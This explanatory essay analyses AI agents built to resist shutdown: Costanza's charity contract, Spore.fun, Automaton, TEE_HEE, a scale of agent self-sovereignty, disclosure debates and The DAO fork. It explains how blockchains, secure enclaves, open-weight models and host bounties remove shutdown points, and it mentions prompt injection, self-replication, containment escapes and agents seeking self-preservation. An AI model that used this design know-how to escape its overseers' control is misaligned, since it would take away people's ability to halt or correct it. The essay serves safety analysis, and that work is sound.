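# Releasing working infrastructure for unstoppable AI agents as a harmless demonstration

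## Background on agents, blockchains and disclosure

An unstoppable AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, built so that no single party, including its maker, can shut it down. Developers build such agents from existing parts: blockchains, cryptocurrency, protected regions of computer chips, and AI models that anyone can download. In spring 2026, Andrew Russell published an agent named Costanza that gives to charity, and released the infrastructure that keeps it running, partly as a safety warning. Security researchers use the term "proof of concept" for a working example like this, which shows that an attack or a system is possible. They have argued for decades about when to publish one.

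### How an ordinary agent runs, and who can stop it

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, plan towards goals, adapt as it carries out multi-step tasks, and interact with its environment, for instance by creating files or acting on the web.

An agent combines a model, which produces text, with a conventional program that turns the text into action. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the legal power to halt machines, uses the example of an email. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the surrounding program, which has access to the mail account, sends the message. The program then passes the result back to the model, which produces the next request, and the cycle repeats. As Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) explain in *Trustless Autonomy*, each step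 costs money because it triggers a paid call to the company that runs the model.

An ordinary agent depends on a host, a model provider and an account holder. The host, usually a cloud company, owns the computer on which the program runs and can shut it down. The model provider runs the model on its own servers and answers the program's calls. If it bans the account or retires the model, the agent stops immediately. The account holder, the person or firm that started the agent, pays for the calls and controls the agent's credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let the program use other services. The account holder can stop paying or revoke a credential at any time.

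In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and that Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1. Any agent whose program called one of those models had to switch to another or stop working.

The account holder also matters because logging, oversight, incident response and legal liability all depend on that person. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a human funds the agent, arranges its computing, sets its objective and answers for the consequences. Without that human, there is nobody to send a court order to.

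Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent, but none of them is perfect. If the host shuts down the server, someone can start the program again elsewhere. If the provider stops the model, instructions already issued may still go through, and if the account holder cuts off one tool, the program may use another. The chip maker and the electricity company could in principle intervene too, but no halt at any level can recall a message already sent or a payment already made. Still, the program around the model is conventional software, and closing an account or revoking a credential will stop it whatever the model produces.

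Regulators and developers now expect that kind of control. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "interruptibility" among its principles for managing agents, meaning that human operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or similar control for high-risk systems. An unstoppable agent is deliberately designed not to meet this expectation, using technologies that each take some control away from a particular party.

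### Money and rules that no one can recall

A blockchain is a record shared by many independent computers. Each keeps a copy, and a new entry counts only once enough of them agree on it. Nobody can change an old entry unnoticed, because the altered copy would disagree with the others. A cryptocurrency is money that exists as entries in such a record. To spend it, an owner needs a private key, a long secret number used to make signatures that nobody can make without it. A cryptocurrency wallet is the software or device that keeps the key, and anyone who has the key can spend the money.

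*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes banks as a chokepoint because they must identify their customers, and they, or the governments that oversee them, can freeze an account or halt a payment. On a blockchain, nobody generally has that power. This weakens a person's control over an agent they launch with its own wallet. The agent can pay for its own computing, so it no longer needs the person to pay its bills, and if the person has second thoughts, they cannot ask a bank to stop its payments.

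A blockchain also has no authority that can undo a mistaken transfer, whereas a bank can often reverse a mistaken payment. Marino and Juels cite an agent named Lobstar Wilde that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip.

Companies still have some control where cryptocurrency meets the ordinary economy. Exchanges, which swap it for dollars or euros, can refuse customers. Some wallets are custodial, so a company keeps the customer's key and can withhold it. Issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can freeze their own tokens. Marino and Juels consider all of these real limits on what an agent could get away with, but imperfect ones, because money launderers still favour stablecoins despite the freezes.

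A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under conditions set in its code. It runs as written because every computer in the network checks each instruction. Hu and Rong (2026) explain in *Sovereign Agents* that no single party, including the original author, can change or end the contract unless the author built in that power at the start. Some authors do. Otherwise, the maker, who is ordinarily also the account holder, has less control over the contract, and if they regret launching it, they can't delete it as they could a normal program.

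Even when no single party can override a program on a blockchain, the network's users can sometimes do so together. In 2016, users of the Ethereum blockchain overrode The DAO, a pooled investment fund that was itself a smart contract, after it went badly wrong. According to Hu and Fangting, this took a contested change to the entire network. Few programs will ever prompt that much effort.

### Machines and models that answer to no one in particular

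A smart contract can hold an agent's money and enforce its rules, but the heavy computation of running an AI model usually happens off the blockchain, on someone's machine. The owner of an ordinary machine can read its memory, copy the agent's private key and edit the agent's instructions. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, prevents this. It is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner, the operating system and the cloud company's administrators cannot read or alter. Hu and Fangting add that an agent can generate its keys inside the enclave, in which case the person who deployed the agent cannot extract them or sign a payment in its place.

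The enclave removes only part of the host's control. The host can no longer take the agent's money or alter its behaviour, but it can still shut the agent down, because the enclave protects the agent's memory and not its power supply. The agent can survive a shutdown only if other hosts are ready to run it. Hu and Rong describe networks in which independent operators rent out their hardware in exchange for tokens, so one operator's refusal need not end the agent.

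The industry has settled on attestation to let people rely on a program running on a stranger's computer. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that a particular program ran unmodified. The enclave produces a fingerprint of the running code, and anyone can compare it with the fingerprint of the code they expected. Users can therefore check the program without knowing or trusting the machine's owner. This makes hosts interchangeable and leaves each with little leverage, although attestation itself doesn't stop anyone from doing anything.

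People in this field call such arrangements "trustless". Hu and colleagues, who interviewed experts, founders and developers working on them, caution that these arrangements often only shift trust to the code, the hardware or the people who govern the network. For example, an agent in an enclave depends on the chip maker having made a secure chip instead of on its host being honest.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download. Once someone has a copy, the model provider has almost no control over how they use it. The provider has no account to ban and no server to switch off, so it can do little more than object publicly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the spread of released weights as irreversible and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Hu and colleagues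 cite research in which a few hours of further training completely removed an open-weight model's safety guardrails.

Somebody still has to host the downloaded model, but the program using it doesn't always need an account holder. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a paper about hypothetical agents that outlive their owners, reports that some services already sell the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. A program with a funded wallet can therefore pay for its model's answers itself.

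An agent that combined all of these parts would have one remaining weakness, its need for money. In Hu and Fangting's account, such an agent can go bankrupt but cannot die, because it freezes when its wallet cannot cover the next transaction and revives as soon as anyone tops the wallet up, even decades later. Their paper is a work of speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, and its picture of agents running for decades is conjecture, but the components are real and on sale. Agents fit this picture to different degrees, and Hu and Rong stress that an agent with all the right code is still easy to stop if it runs on an ordinary commercial cloud.

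Hu and Rong distinguish autonomy, which means acting without continuous human direction, from resistance to being shut down. An agent on a cloud server may work entirely unsupervised and still be easy to shut down. A program also doesn't need to be clever to be hard to stop, since even a simple one that follows rigid rules may be impossible for any one person to interrupt.

### What keeps an agent running, and what it does

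An agent's deployment stack is the software and services that keep it running. The payload is what the released system does once it runs, such as donating to charity. In a vending machine, the cabinet, cooling, coin slot and electricity supply are the stack, and the chocolate bars are the payload. The owner could replace the chocolate with cigarettes without changing the wiring.

Someone watching a charitable agent at work sees mostly the payload, but a programmer who downloads its code also gets the stack. When people disagree about whether such a release is harmless, often some are judging the payload and others the stack.

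### Three ways to publish a dangerous finding

Computer security researchers have long dealt with knowledge that helps both attackers and defenders, and they disclose it in roughly three ways. Under full disclosure, the finder of a flaw publishes everything at once, often with a working example. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after an agreed time. Under restricted disclosure, the finder gives the sensitive material only to vetted people.

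In June 2026, Anthropic applied the restricted approach to a model instead of a finding. According to Perez, it loosened some safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave that version only to a few organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. The public got Fable 5, the same model with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

The defenders against unstoppable agents are those who could prevent or limit harm, including cloud companies, chip makers, exchanges and regulators. The attackers are people who want to run the same stack with a harmful payload. Publishing a working, harmless example gives it to both groups at the same time, raising the question of which group learns more from it.

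## The Costanza release and the argument for it

Andrew Russell announced Costanza in early May 2026 on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. He posted as aruss under *Show HN*, the forum's label for new projects, and introduced "an autonomous AI agent that can't be turned off", which had taken him a couple of months to build. Costanza is a smart contract that collects donations and passes money on to charity, with an AI model making the decisions. It runs on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum.

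The name comes from the sitcom *Seinfeld*, in which George Costanza invents a charity called the Human Fund to get out of buying Christmas presents. Russell used the charity's name for the agent's website. When a commenter couldn't find the connection, Russell replied that the reference had amused him at the beginning and then stuck.

### One decision a day

Because the contract can't run a large AI model itself, Costanza has to rent somebody's computer for each decision. Once a day, the contract offers a bounty to anyone who will run Hermes 4 70B, an open-weight model. Hosts compete in a reverse auction, where the lowest bid wins. The winner runs the model inside a secure enclave and sends back its output with an attestation. The contract checks the attestation, carries out the model's decision and pays the host. Hosts also stake money that they lose if they don't do their part, which gives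 them a reason to keep the cycle going.

Russell writes that Costanza has no operator and that "not even I can turn him off". The design removes the people who can ordinarily stop an agent. No model provider can stop Costanza by closing an account, because anyone can download Hermes 4. If one host drops out, another can bid the next day. Russell has no credential that would let him end the contract. However, Base, the chip makers and the flow of donations remain possible points of failure.

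The model can only donate, invest, adjust the commissions paid for referrals, or do nothing. The contract won't carry out anything else, and Russell's claim that Costanza is harmless rests on that limit rather than on the model's good character.

In the launch post, Russell names prompt injection as the weakness. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them instead of its maker's. Costanza is open to this by design, because anyone who donates can also send it a message. Russell argues that even a successful injection could not make the agent do anything harmful, and that "at worst he donates suboptimally". A donor might reasonably mind that more than Russell does, but nobody outside the fund would be harmed.

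Attestation doesn't protect against bad decisions. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, an academic survey of how the two technologies combine, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain that trusted hardware can't show that a program reflects what people wanted, or that its inputs were true. If a stranger talked Costanza into a foolish donation, the attestation would still be valid.

### What Russell published, and why

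Along with the live agent, Russell published an essay on his own site, a technical whitepaper and the code. The release therefore included both the deployment stack and the payload.

Some of this openness follows from the design. The fingerprint in an attestation means little to someone who has never seen the code. As Allen and colleagues point out, an agent with secret code can prove that its code ran correctly without giving anyone grounds to trust that code. A donor who wants to confirm that Costanza gives to charity needs to read the program or rely on someone who has. Blockchains also don't keep their contents confidential unless their designers add a way to. A developer who wanted strangers to fund an ownerless charity therefore had a good reason to publish the code, apart from any wish to warn people.

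He did not strictly have to publish the code. The survey describes an alternative in which an AI model inside an enclave inspects private code and issues a public verdict tied to the code's fingerprint. But the survey treats the reliability of such audits as an open research question, and it is hard to warn people about a design while hiding it.

Russell's reasons were partly curiosity and partly the wish to give a safety warning. He writes in the launch post that the point of the project is "to make the framework legible while the agent ...". He says that nothing in the mechanism is specific to philanthropy and that the same parts could run agents that do anything. In his examples, an agent could update its own model's weights, write and launch its own smart contracts, or hire people, all without an off switch.

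Costanza does none of those things, so Russell's examples are extrapolations from a much more limited agent. The extrapolation is plausible for the stack, which only has to deliver a decision and prove where it came from. It is weaker for the payloads, because an agent that hires people has to find them, brief them and judge their work. Costanza's daily choice among four options provides no evidence that a model running this way could do this.

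The launch post also reads more like a product announcement than a security advisory. It doesn't name any company or authority that should act, and it asks people only to read about the project and perhaps donate. A warning addressed to no one can still be sincere, but it depends on the right people happening to see it.

### A quiet reception

An hour after Russell posted, the announcement had four points (the forum's measure of approval) and two comments from other people, neither of which mentioned safety. One commenter welcomed the blending of "the biggest two tech trends of the past decade". The other called the work interesting and noted that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had recently discussed something similar.

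The only other reaction to surface is AInauten's *Show HN*, a note on an AI news site. It praises Costanza as "a tidy piece of research engineering" and recommends it to AI builders as a reference pattern, though not as a blueprint for a finished product. It also warns about "how fast ungoverned agents tip over once someone tweaks the rules", so at least one reader drew the lesson Russell intended. However, the note is brief and unsigned, and it addresses people who build agents rather than people who might have to stop them.

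Specialists seem to have taken little notice of Costanza. Allen and colleagues published their survey in June 2026, a month after Costanza's release, and revised it in August. Its section on this kind of agent does not mention Costanza. They may have known of it and left it out, but a working example would have been an obvious citation.

A brief search in December 2026 found no later press coverage, no copies or modified versions of the code, and no indication of whether Costanza was still running. This is weak evidence against misuse, because anyone who adapted the code to cause harm would have no reason to announce it. Even if the agent had stopped, a new donation might restart it.

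### The argument, reconstructed

Russell doesn't set out a formal case for publishing. The following is a reconstruction of the argument that his release needs if it is to count as a net help to safety:

1. The threat from unstoppable agents is real, and those who could act against it have not grasped it.
2. Working code shows the threat better than a description or a closed demonstration would.
3. Defenders can use what they learn from it.
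4. Attackers gain little that they lacked before.
5. The harmless payload keeps the demonstration itself from doing harm.

Therefore, the release informs defenders more than it helps attackers.

In the launch post, Russell says outright that the payload is harmless. He also says that the machinery could run dangerous agents, which is half of the opening premise. He only implies the other half, that the people who matter have missed this, by offering the project as a warning. He comes close to the premise about working code when he talks about making the framework legible, but he doesn't compare code with other ways of doing that. He doesn't state that defenders can use the knowledge or that attackers gain little from it, and the conclusion doesn't follow without those two premises.

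#### Whether the threat is real and overlooked

Allen and colleagues take seriously the threat of "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", which they define as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down. They describe two ways one could arise. Someone could deliberately deploy an agent to persist, perhaps maliciously, or an agent built for ordinary work could escape its confinement and copy itself.

Costanza is direct evidence only for deliberate deployment, which requires neither an escape nor an exceptional model. The survey's evidence on escape includes experiments in which existing models copied themselves on the same machine, and others in which models failed to replicate from start to finish on outside infrastructure, partly because they struggled with identity checks. Confidence in confinement has weakened since then. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models,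 Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

A well-meant agent could cause harm too. According to the survey, the rewards used in training often capture a developer's aims imperfectly. The survey also cites the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek resources and self-preservation, since both help with almost any goal. If nobody can shut the agent down, it will keep acting on a mistake in its objective.

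Some people are openly trying to build unstoppable agents that are harmful or at least indifferent. *ode to tunnel vision*, a forum post by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, quotes a group called Moloch Research, which launched an agent named NAVIR in late 2024 as performance art about an AI that hoards computing power. The group later set out to make NAVIR pay for itself and run on independent hosts in several countries so that nobody could stop it. When asked how they would prevent dangerous developments, its makers replied, "We are here to break the rules, not define them."

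This shows that the ambition exists, but it is somewhat weaker evidence of the danger. NAVIR's makers wrote that it was still under development and that no AI system had yet achieved full autonomy. The forum post also concedes that many supposedly independent agents run on ordinary commercial clouds, where the host can shut them down. Allen and colleagues themselves list working out which of these threats are realistic as a research task. The first half of the premise is well supported if it means that such agents are possible and that people want them, but there is much less evidence of how much harm they would do.

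The claim that people have overlooked the threat is less well supported. *ode to tunnel vision* reports that a search of a leading AI safety forum found no discussion of these agents, and blames the field's contempt for cryptocurrency. It says that people worried about powerful systems inside large laboratories had dismissed the crypto world as full of scams and stopped watching it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one person's search, which the paper admits may have been botched.

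Academics had already written about the subject. Marino and Juels published their warning in July 2025, ten months before Costanza. They argued that cryptocurrency and smart contracts open new routes to harm, which they grouped under autonomy, anonymity and automaticity, and they proposed responses such as testing agents' blockchain abilities before deployment. Juels later co-edited the 2026 survey. But the premise is about people who could act, such as cloud companies, exchanges and regulators, and neither an academic paper nor a gap on a discussion forum shows what those people understood.

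#### Whether code shows it better

Russell might argue that those earlier warnings help the case for releasing code, because nobody acted on them, which suggests that words weren't enough. A description also leaves room for doubt about whether the parts fit together. Costanza shows that they do, and it gives a rough measure of the difficulty, since one developer built it in a couple of months.

A closed demonstration could have provided much of the same evidence. Russell might have run the agent for a few cloud companies or regulators without publishing the code. They would have learned that the design works, and anyone given a copy of the code could have examined it in detail under an agreement not to share it. But a lone developer can't easily get a regulator or a large company to attend a private showing. A public release needs nobody's permission, and it allows inspection by people he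 would never have thought to invite.

He could also have run Costanza publicly while publishing less about it. Onlookers would still have seen an agent give money away without an operator, though donors would have had less reason to trust it. So the persuasiveness of a working system is not enough to support the premise, which also requires that defenders learn something from the released code that they would not learn from watching the system.

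The reception gives the premise little support. The release drew two friendly comments in the first hour and a note for AI builders, and the most relevant survey doesn't include it. This suggests that working code attracted no more attention than the papers had. A demonstration can convince everyone who examines it and still fail as a warning because so few of them are defenders.

#### Whether defenders can use it

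When a researcher finds a flaw in software, a company can usually fix it. Costanza has no such company, and its maker intended the lack of control that it demonstrates.

Allen and colleagues ask, as an open research question, which technical and institutional mechanisms could reliably detect and shut down such agents when no single party has the authority or ability to intervene. They discuss safeguards such as spending limits and automatic halts after suspicious activity. These protect people only if someone has built them into the agent or the services it uses, and a malicious developer has an incentive to leave them out of the agent.

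The law has a similar gap. Financial regulation has mostly applied to businesses that convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money, and to whoever operates a service. According to the survey, it is unclear who the rules could be enforced against if no human directs an agent's transactions.

A working example still gives researchers something concrete to study, and an exchange or a chip maker might recognise its own role in the design for the first time. But the premise holds only if defenders have some power that they will use better after seeing Costanza, and the launch post doesn't identify one.

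#### Whether attackers gain little

The release should be judged by its marginal uplift, meaning what it adds to an attacker's abilities beyond what was already available. The best evidence in Russell's favour is that a similar project existed before Costanza. Hu and Fangting describe Spore.fun, which launched in 2024 and runs agents that keep their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay for their upkeep, and produce successor agents. Researchers who studied it recorded agents surviving and dying out under real market pressure, and exploiting quirks of the platform.

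According to the research quoted in *ode to tunnel vision*, each Spore.fun agent runs inside a secure enclave, no human directly controls it after launch, and it reproduces once its token reaches a set market value. The agents use the ElizaOS framework, whose code is also public. Somebody who wanted a self-funding agent that nobody controls therefore had a model to follow well before May 2026, and that model's purpose was much less harmless than charity.

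Russell's code still provides some uplift despite the earlier projects. He spent a couple of months joining the parts together, and anyone who reuses his code saves some of that work. How much they save depends on their skill, how closely their aims match his design, and how much of the work the earlier projects had already made easy.

#### Whether the payload is enough

The harmless payload protects people from Costanza itself, because Russell's four permitted actions limit what the agent can do with its money. That deserves credit, since many computer security demonstrations have involved live hazards. But anyone who copies the code need not keep that limit, as Russell accepts when he lists what else the mechanism could run.

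This premise therefore removes one possible cost of the release and leaves the comparison between attackers and defenders to the others.

#### How the premises fit together

Two of the premises are in tension. If people learn far more from working code than from a description, attackers should learn more from it too. And if attackers gain little from the release because the components and earlier projects were already so public, defenders could have learned about the threat from the same sources.

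Both premises can still be true if attackers already knew more than defenders did. Attackers might have followed these projects for years because they wanted to use them, while defenders had their attention elsewhere. Defenders could then learn something from the code that attackers already knew. The newcomer's complaint about the AI safety field's distaste for cryptocurrency describes the defenders' side of this. The explanation also requires capable attackers to have already known how to build what Russell built, and his launch post contains no evidence about them.

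## What "unstoppable" means

Russell introduced Costanza as an agent "that can't be turned off". That phrase could express any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

In its weakest sense, "unstoppable" means that the maker cannot stop the agent, because they kept no key, password or switch that would end it. A stronger sense is that no single party can stop it, whether that is the maker, a host, a model provider, a chip maker or a government. A still stronger sense is that the agent would keep running even if several of these parties worked together to stop it. The word can also be a prediction that the agent will in fact keep running. That prediction can fail without anyone deciding to stop the agent, for example if it runs out of money. A program that is easy to stop may also keep running for a long time. A forgotten program on an office computer may run for ten years, although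 any employee could unplug it.

People who call an agent unstoppable usually mean that no single party can stop it. Several parties acting together might still be able to, and the agent might not run forever. A reader who learns that Costanza's own maker can't switch it off may miss both points.

### A scale of independence

Four computer scientists in Singapore and California proposed a way to grade such agents in April 2026, a few weeks before Costanza appeared. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain itself by acquiring and spending resources, and that can plan, decide and act online without continuing human participation. Such an agent has four properties: it works without real-time oversight, pays its own costs, adapts when conditions change, and can move or copy itself between computers. Its ability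 to copy itself makes it "practically difficult" for any single actor to shut it down.

That wording is careful. "Practically difficult" is weaker than "impossible", and the definition refers only to single parties, not to several actors working together.

Qu and colleagues treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree and divide it into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
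|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using a human sponsor's accounts, computers and money | The sponsor ends the program or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold its own money and earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down the one place where it runs, however rich it is |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies of itself elsewhere, so that no one machine matters | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear |
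| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own strategies, tools and code | Qu and colleagues list no single choke point |

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue covers its operating cost over some period, such as a week:

E[R] ≥ C

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue. C is the total it spends on running its model, outside tools, rented computers, transactions and failed attempts.

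The condition concerns averages, so an agent can meet it and still run out of money. Suppose an agent costs $5 a day to run and earns $150 every 30 days, so it breaks even. If it starts with $50 and its income arrives on the twentieth day, it will use up the $50 by the tenth and stop. Qu and colleagues therefore expect a viable agent to keep reserves for lean periods.

Level 3 brings in a second condition, that copies appear faster than defenders take them down:

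λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Each λ is a rate, such as copies per week. If an agent starts eight working copies a week while defenders remove ten, a population of forty will be gone in twenty weeks. If defenders remove only six, the population grows. This condition depends on the defenders as much as on the agent. The same program could meet it while nobody is looking and fail it once a few large hosts start to pay attention.

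Qu and colleagues also consider whether copies might have wallets entirely of their own, share one with the developer, or pay the developer a kind of tax on their surplus. A developer who shares the wallet can withdraw the money the copies need to run. Qu and colleagues expect shared and taxed arrangements to come early, because developers profit from them. If they are right, people who build such agents for money will often keep some control, and a developer who gives up all control is more likely to be an experimenter or an ideologue.

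In April 2026 they knew of no agent that had reached Level 4, mainly because agents struggled to earn enough money to support themselves. They still said such agents could appear soon, because developers already had most of the parts. Earning money has since become less of an obstacle.

The scale is useful, but it measures independence in general, of which resistance to shutdown is only one part. It also assumes that an agent first earns money, then copies itself, then adapts. The agents that developers have released don't follow this order closely.

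### Agents whose makers could still stop them

TEE_HEE was an agent that posted on X (formerly Twitter) every half hour. Its makers, the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain research group Flashbots, released it in 2024 to address the suspicion that humans were secretly choosing or editing the posts of popular AI personalities online. A secure enclave held the account's password, so the makers couldn't read it or post in the agent's place.

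This lasted for a week, after which the enclave released the credentials to a human administrator, who could recover the account or pass it to another AI. The makers could also have stopped the agent sooner. They pointed out that it ran on a single machine and that they could "simply pull the power plug". The outside service that supplied its model's answers could also have stopped it.

TEE_HEE's makers gave up control over what the agent posted but kept control over whether it ran. These two kinds of control are easy to confuse because a maker can be locked out of either. The agent had a cryptocurrency wallet, but its makers don't describe it earning enough to pay for its own operation, so it belongs at Level 1.

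Spore.fun, the breeding experiment launched in December 2024, was more ambitious. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months and interviewed two of its developers. Meme coins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble, paid for the agents' upkeep. An agent could produce offspring, with slightly altered settings, only after its coin reached a total value of $500,000. An agent that did not reach this target within a set time, such as fourteen days, was supposed to destroy itself.

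The breeding rule worked, and the original agent had thirteen descendants over the next four generations. By May 18, 2025, less than five months after the launch, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Nobody had campaigned to take the descendants down. Part of the trouble came from traders whose bots bought up new coins at the moment of launch, which left the new agents short of money. The developers twice changed how agents launched their coins, and Hu and Rong consider these changes crucial to the survival of later generations. The experiment was meant to run without people, but it needed their help to keep going. It also exposes a gap in the condition for Level 3, which compares new copies only with takedowns and leaves out copies lost to bankruptcy. Spore.fun had the machinery of a Level 3 agent while its population collapsed.

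The developers also had a kill switch that could end any agent at will. X also had power over the agents, which needed an audience to sell their coins. It capped each account at 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools, and in April 2025 banned accounts it judged inauthentic. Hu and Rong call these layers of control "stacked veto points" and describe the agents' sovereignty as provisional. On their evidence, Spore.fun didn't satisfy even the mildest of the four claims.

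In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton and announced it as the first AI that could earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. According to Conway Research's project page, each agent has its own wallet, can edit its own code, and can start and fund a "child". An agent switches to a cheaper model when its money runs low and stops when its balance reaches zero. Its creator has the right to inspect every change it makes to itself.

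The agents depended on providers that could cut them off, although that list of features sounds like Level 4. They ran on Conway Cloud, a service that Wen was stocking with servers, and he could turn those servers off. They also used commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the model companies could refuse their requests. Copying did little to change this, because a company hosting a hundred copies could stop all of them.

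The money often came from Wen as well. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports that thousands of the agents were running, that they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. Some agents may have been earning money. Wen was vague about which methods worked, saying that a successful agent wouldn't advertise its edge. But agents that depend on their maker's credit card are close to Level 1, whatever else they can do.

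### The argument over Automaton

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen's announcement with "Bro, this is wrong." EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on "Sovereign AI" as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains that his main worry was what he called the feedback distance between humans and AIs. Someone who checks an agent's work every day can correct a mistaken aim within a day, but an agent left unchecked for a year may pursue that aim the whole time, perhaps gathering money and making copies of itself. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site, quotes him calling a longer feedback distance "not a good thing for the world".

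Buterin also objected to the word "sovereign". An agent with its own wallet still depends on the company that runs its model, and he thought it misleading to present such a system as decentralised.

These criticisms are compatible. Automaton's reliance on large companies made its claim to sovereignty false, but it also meant that somebody could intervene if an agent went wrong. A version that matched Wen's description would have resolved the complaint about the label but strengthened the one about feedback.

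Wen defended the project partly on safety grounds, arguing that it was better to build such agents where other people could watch them develop than behind closed doors. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* reports a different defence from Nader Dabit, a technology executive, who said that crypto had always advanced through strange experiments whose value nobody understood at first. The article itself favours more experiments of this kind, but in controlled settings, and expresses unease about agents designed to survive rather than to finish a task.

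Wen's argument resembles Russell's case for releasing Costanza, but it is stronger for Automaton because someone can act on what the public sees. People who saw one of Wen's agents misbehaving could ask him to close the server or ask a model company to cut the agent off. The public can watch every payment Costanza makes, but it has no operator they could ask to stop it. The benefit is limited even for Automaton, because Wen published the code and can shut down only the agents on his own machines.

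### How Costanza could end

Unlike Automaton, Costanza can't copy itself or rewrite its code, and it runs mainly on donations. It is hardly past Level 1 on Qu and colleagues' scale, yet neither Russell, nor any single host, nor the company that trained its model can shut it down. The scale fits Costanza poorly because Qu and colleagues expect an agent to persist through its own skill at finding new computers. Costanza doesn't need that skill because its bounty attracts hosts.

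This arrangement strongly supports the claim that Costanza's maker can't stop it. Whether Costanza will keep running is much less certain, because every decision requires money to pay a host, at least one host willing to bid, and a machine whose attestation the contract will accept.

Russell's figures for Costanza include a treasury of $228. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the winning host charges $5 for each day's decision. Then the money lasts

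228 ÷ 5 = 45.6

or about 45 days without any income. Donations would extend this, and so would successful investments. Costanza's own generosity shortens it. If it gave $100 to charity on the first day, the remaining $128 would last about 25 days, so an agent whose purpose is to give money away has to choose between its purpose and its survival. At this price it meets the break-even condition only if donations and investment returns average $5 a day, before it has given anybody anything.

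If Costanza's treasury ran out, the agent would only go dormant, and a new donation could revive it. A stranger usually can't revive an ordinary agent whose owner has stopped paying. This matters little for a small charity, but if the payload were harmful, defenders would have to keep watching after the money ran out, because a single supporter could restart the agent for a few dollars.

Money isn't enough for a revival, though. Somebody has to think the bounty is worth collecting, and after a year of silence there may be nobody still checking for it. The contract also depends on particular hardware and firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. If hosts no longer had machines that the contract accepted, the agent couldn't revive even with a full treasury. Hu and Fangting picture agents reviving after decades. A contract and its wallet could plausibly last that long, but it is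 much less plausible that the computers and willing strangers an agent like Costanza also needs would still be available.

The hardware requirement also weakens the claim that no single party can stop Costanza. A chip maker can't order Costanza to stop, but it might unknowingly end it by retiring a product. Costanza is probably at greater risk from neglect than from anyone trying to stop it.

### What people can do together

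The strongest evidence about coalitions comes from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. In June 2016, someone exploited a flaw in its code and moved a large share of its money into a separate contract. The network's computers processed the transfers correctly, because the code allowed them.

Ethereum's developers proposed a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that applies only to people who adopt it. Anyone who refuses continues under the old rules, so a disputed fork can split one blockchain into two. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor "any other single entity" could decide whether to fork. Wilcke led the development of Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software. His team let holders of ether, Ethereum's currency, decide whether Geth would adopt the fork by default, in a vote weighted by how much ether each person held.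 Users could still choose the other option. Wilcke warned that a change would soon become impractical, which left little time for debate.

The fork took effect on July 20, five days after his post. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that it moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, from which investors could reclaim their money. Roughly 85% of miners, the operators who added new entries to the blockchain at that time, followed the new version. Buterin called the transfer an "irregular state change", meaning the network had edited the balances directly, which no ordinary transaction could have done.

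So a coalition did override a smart contract, by taking the money. This counts against Qu and colleagues' claim that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the network's own rules. The DAO's money was in contracts rather than a person's wallet, but contracts and wallets are both entries in the same record, and users who can agree to rewrite one could also agree to rewrite the other.

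Many people thought the fork was wrong. Fortune (2016) describes opponents who held that "code is law" and that reversing even a crime would undermine the reason for having a blockchain. They also complained that influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO and stood to get their money back.

Some of them carried on with the old version, which became Ethereum Classic. Its supporters issued a declaration of independence, promising to continue the original blockchain free from "third party interference". Six days after the fork, Buterin (2016) told users in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that anyone who had held ether beforehand now had both currencies. The exploiter's gains were still in place on the old chain. The majority couldn't make the minority use the record it had chosen.

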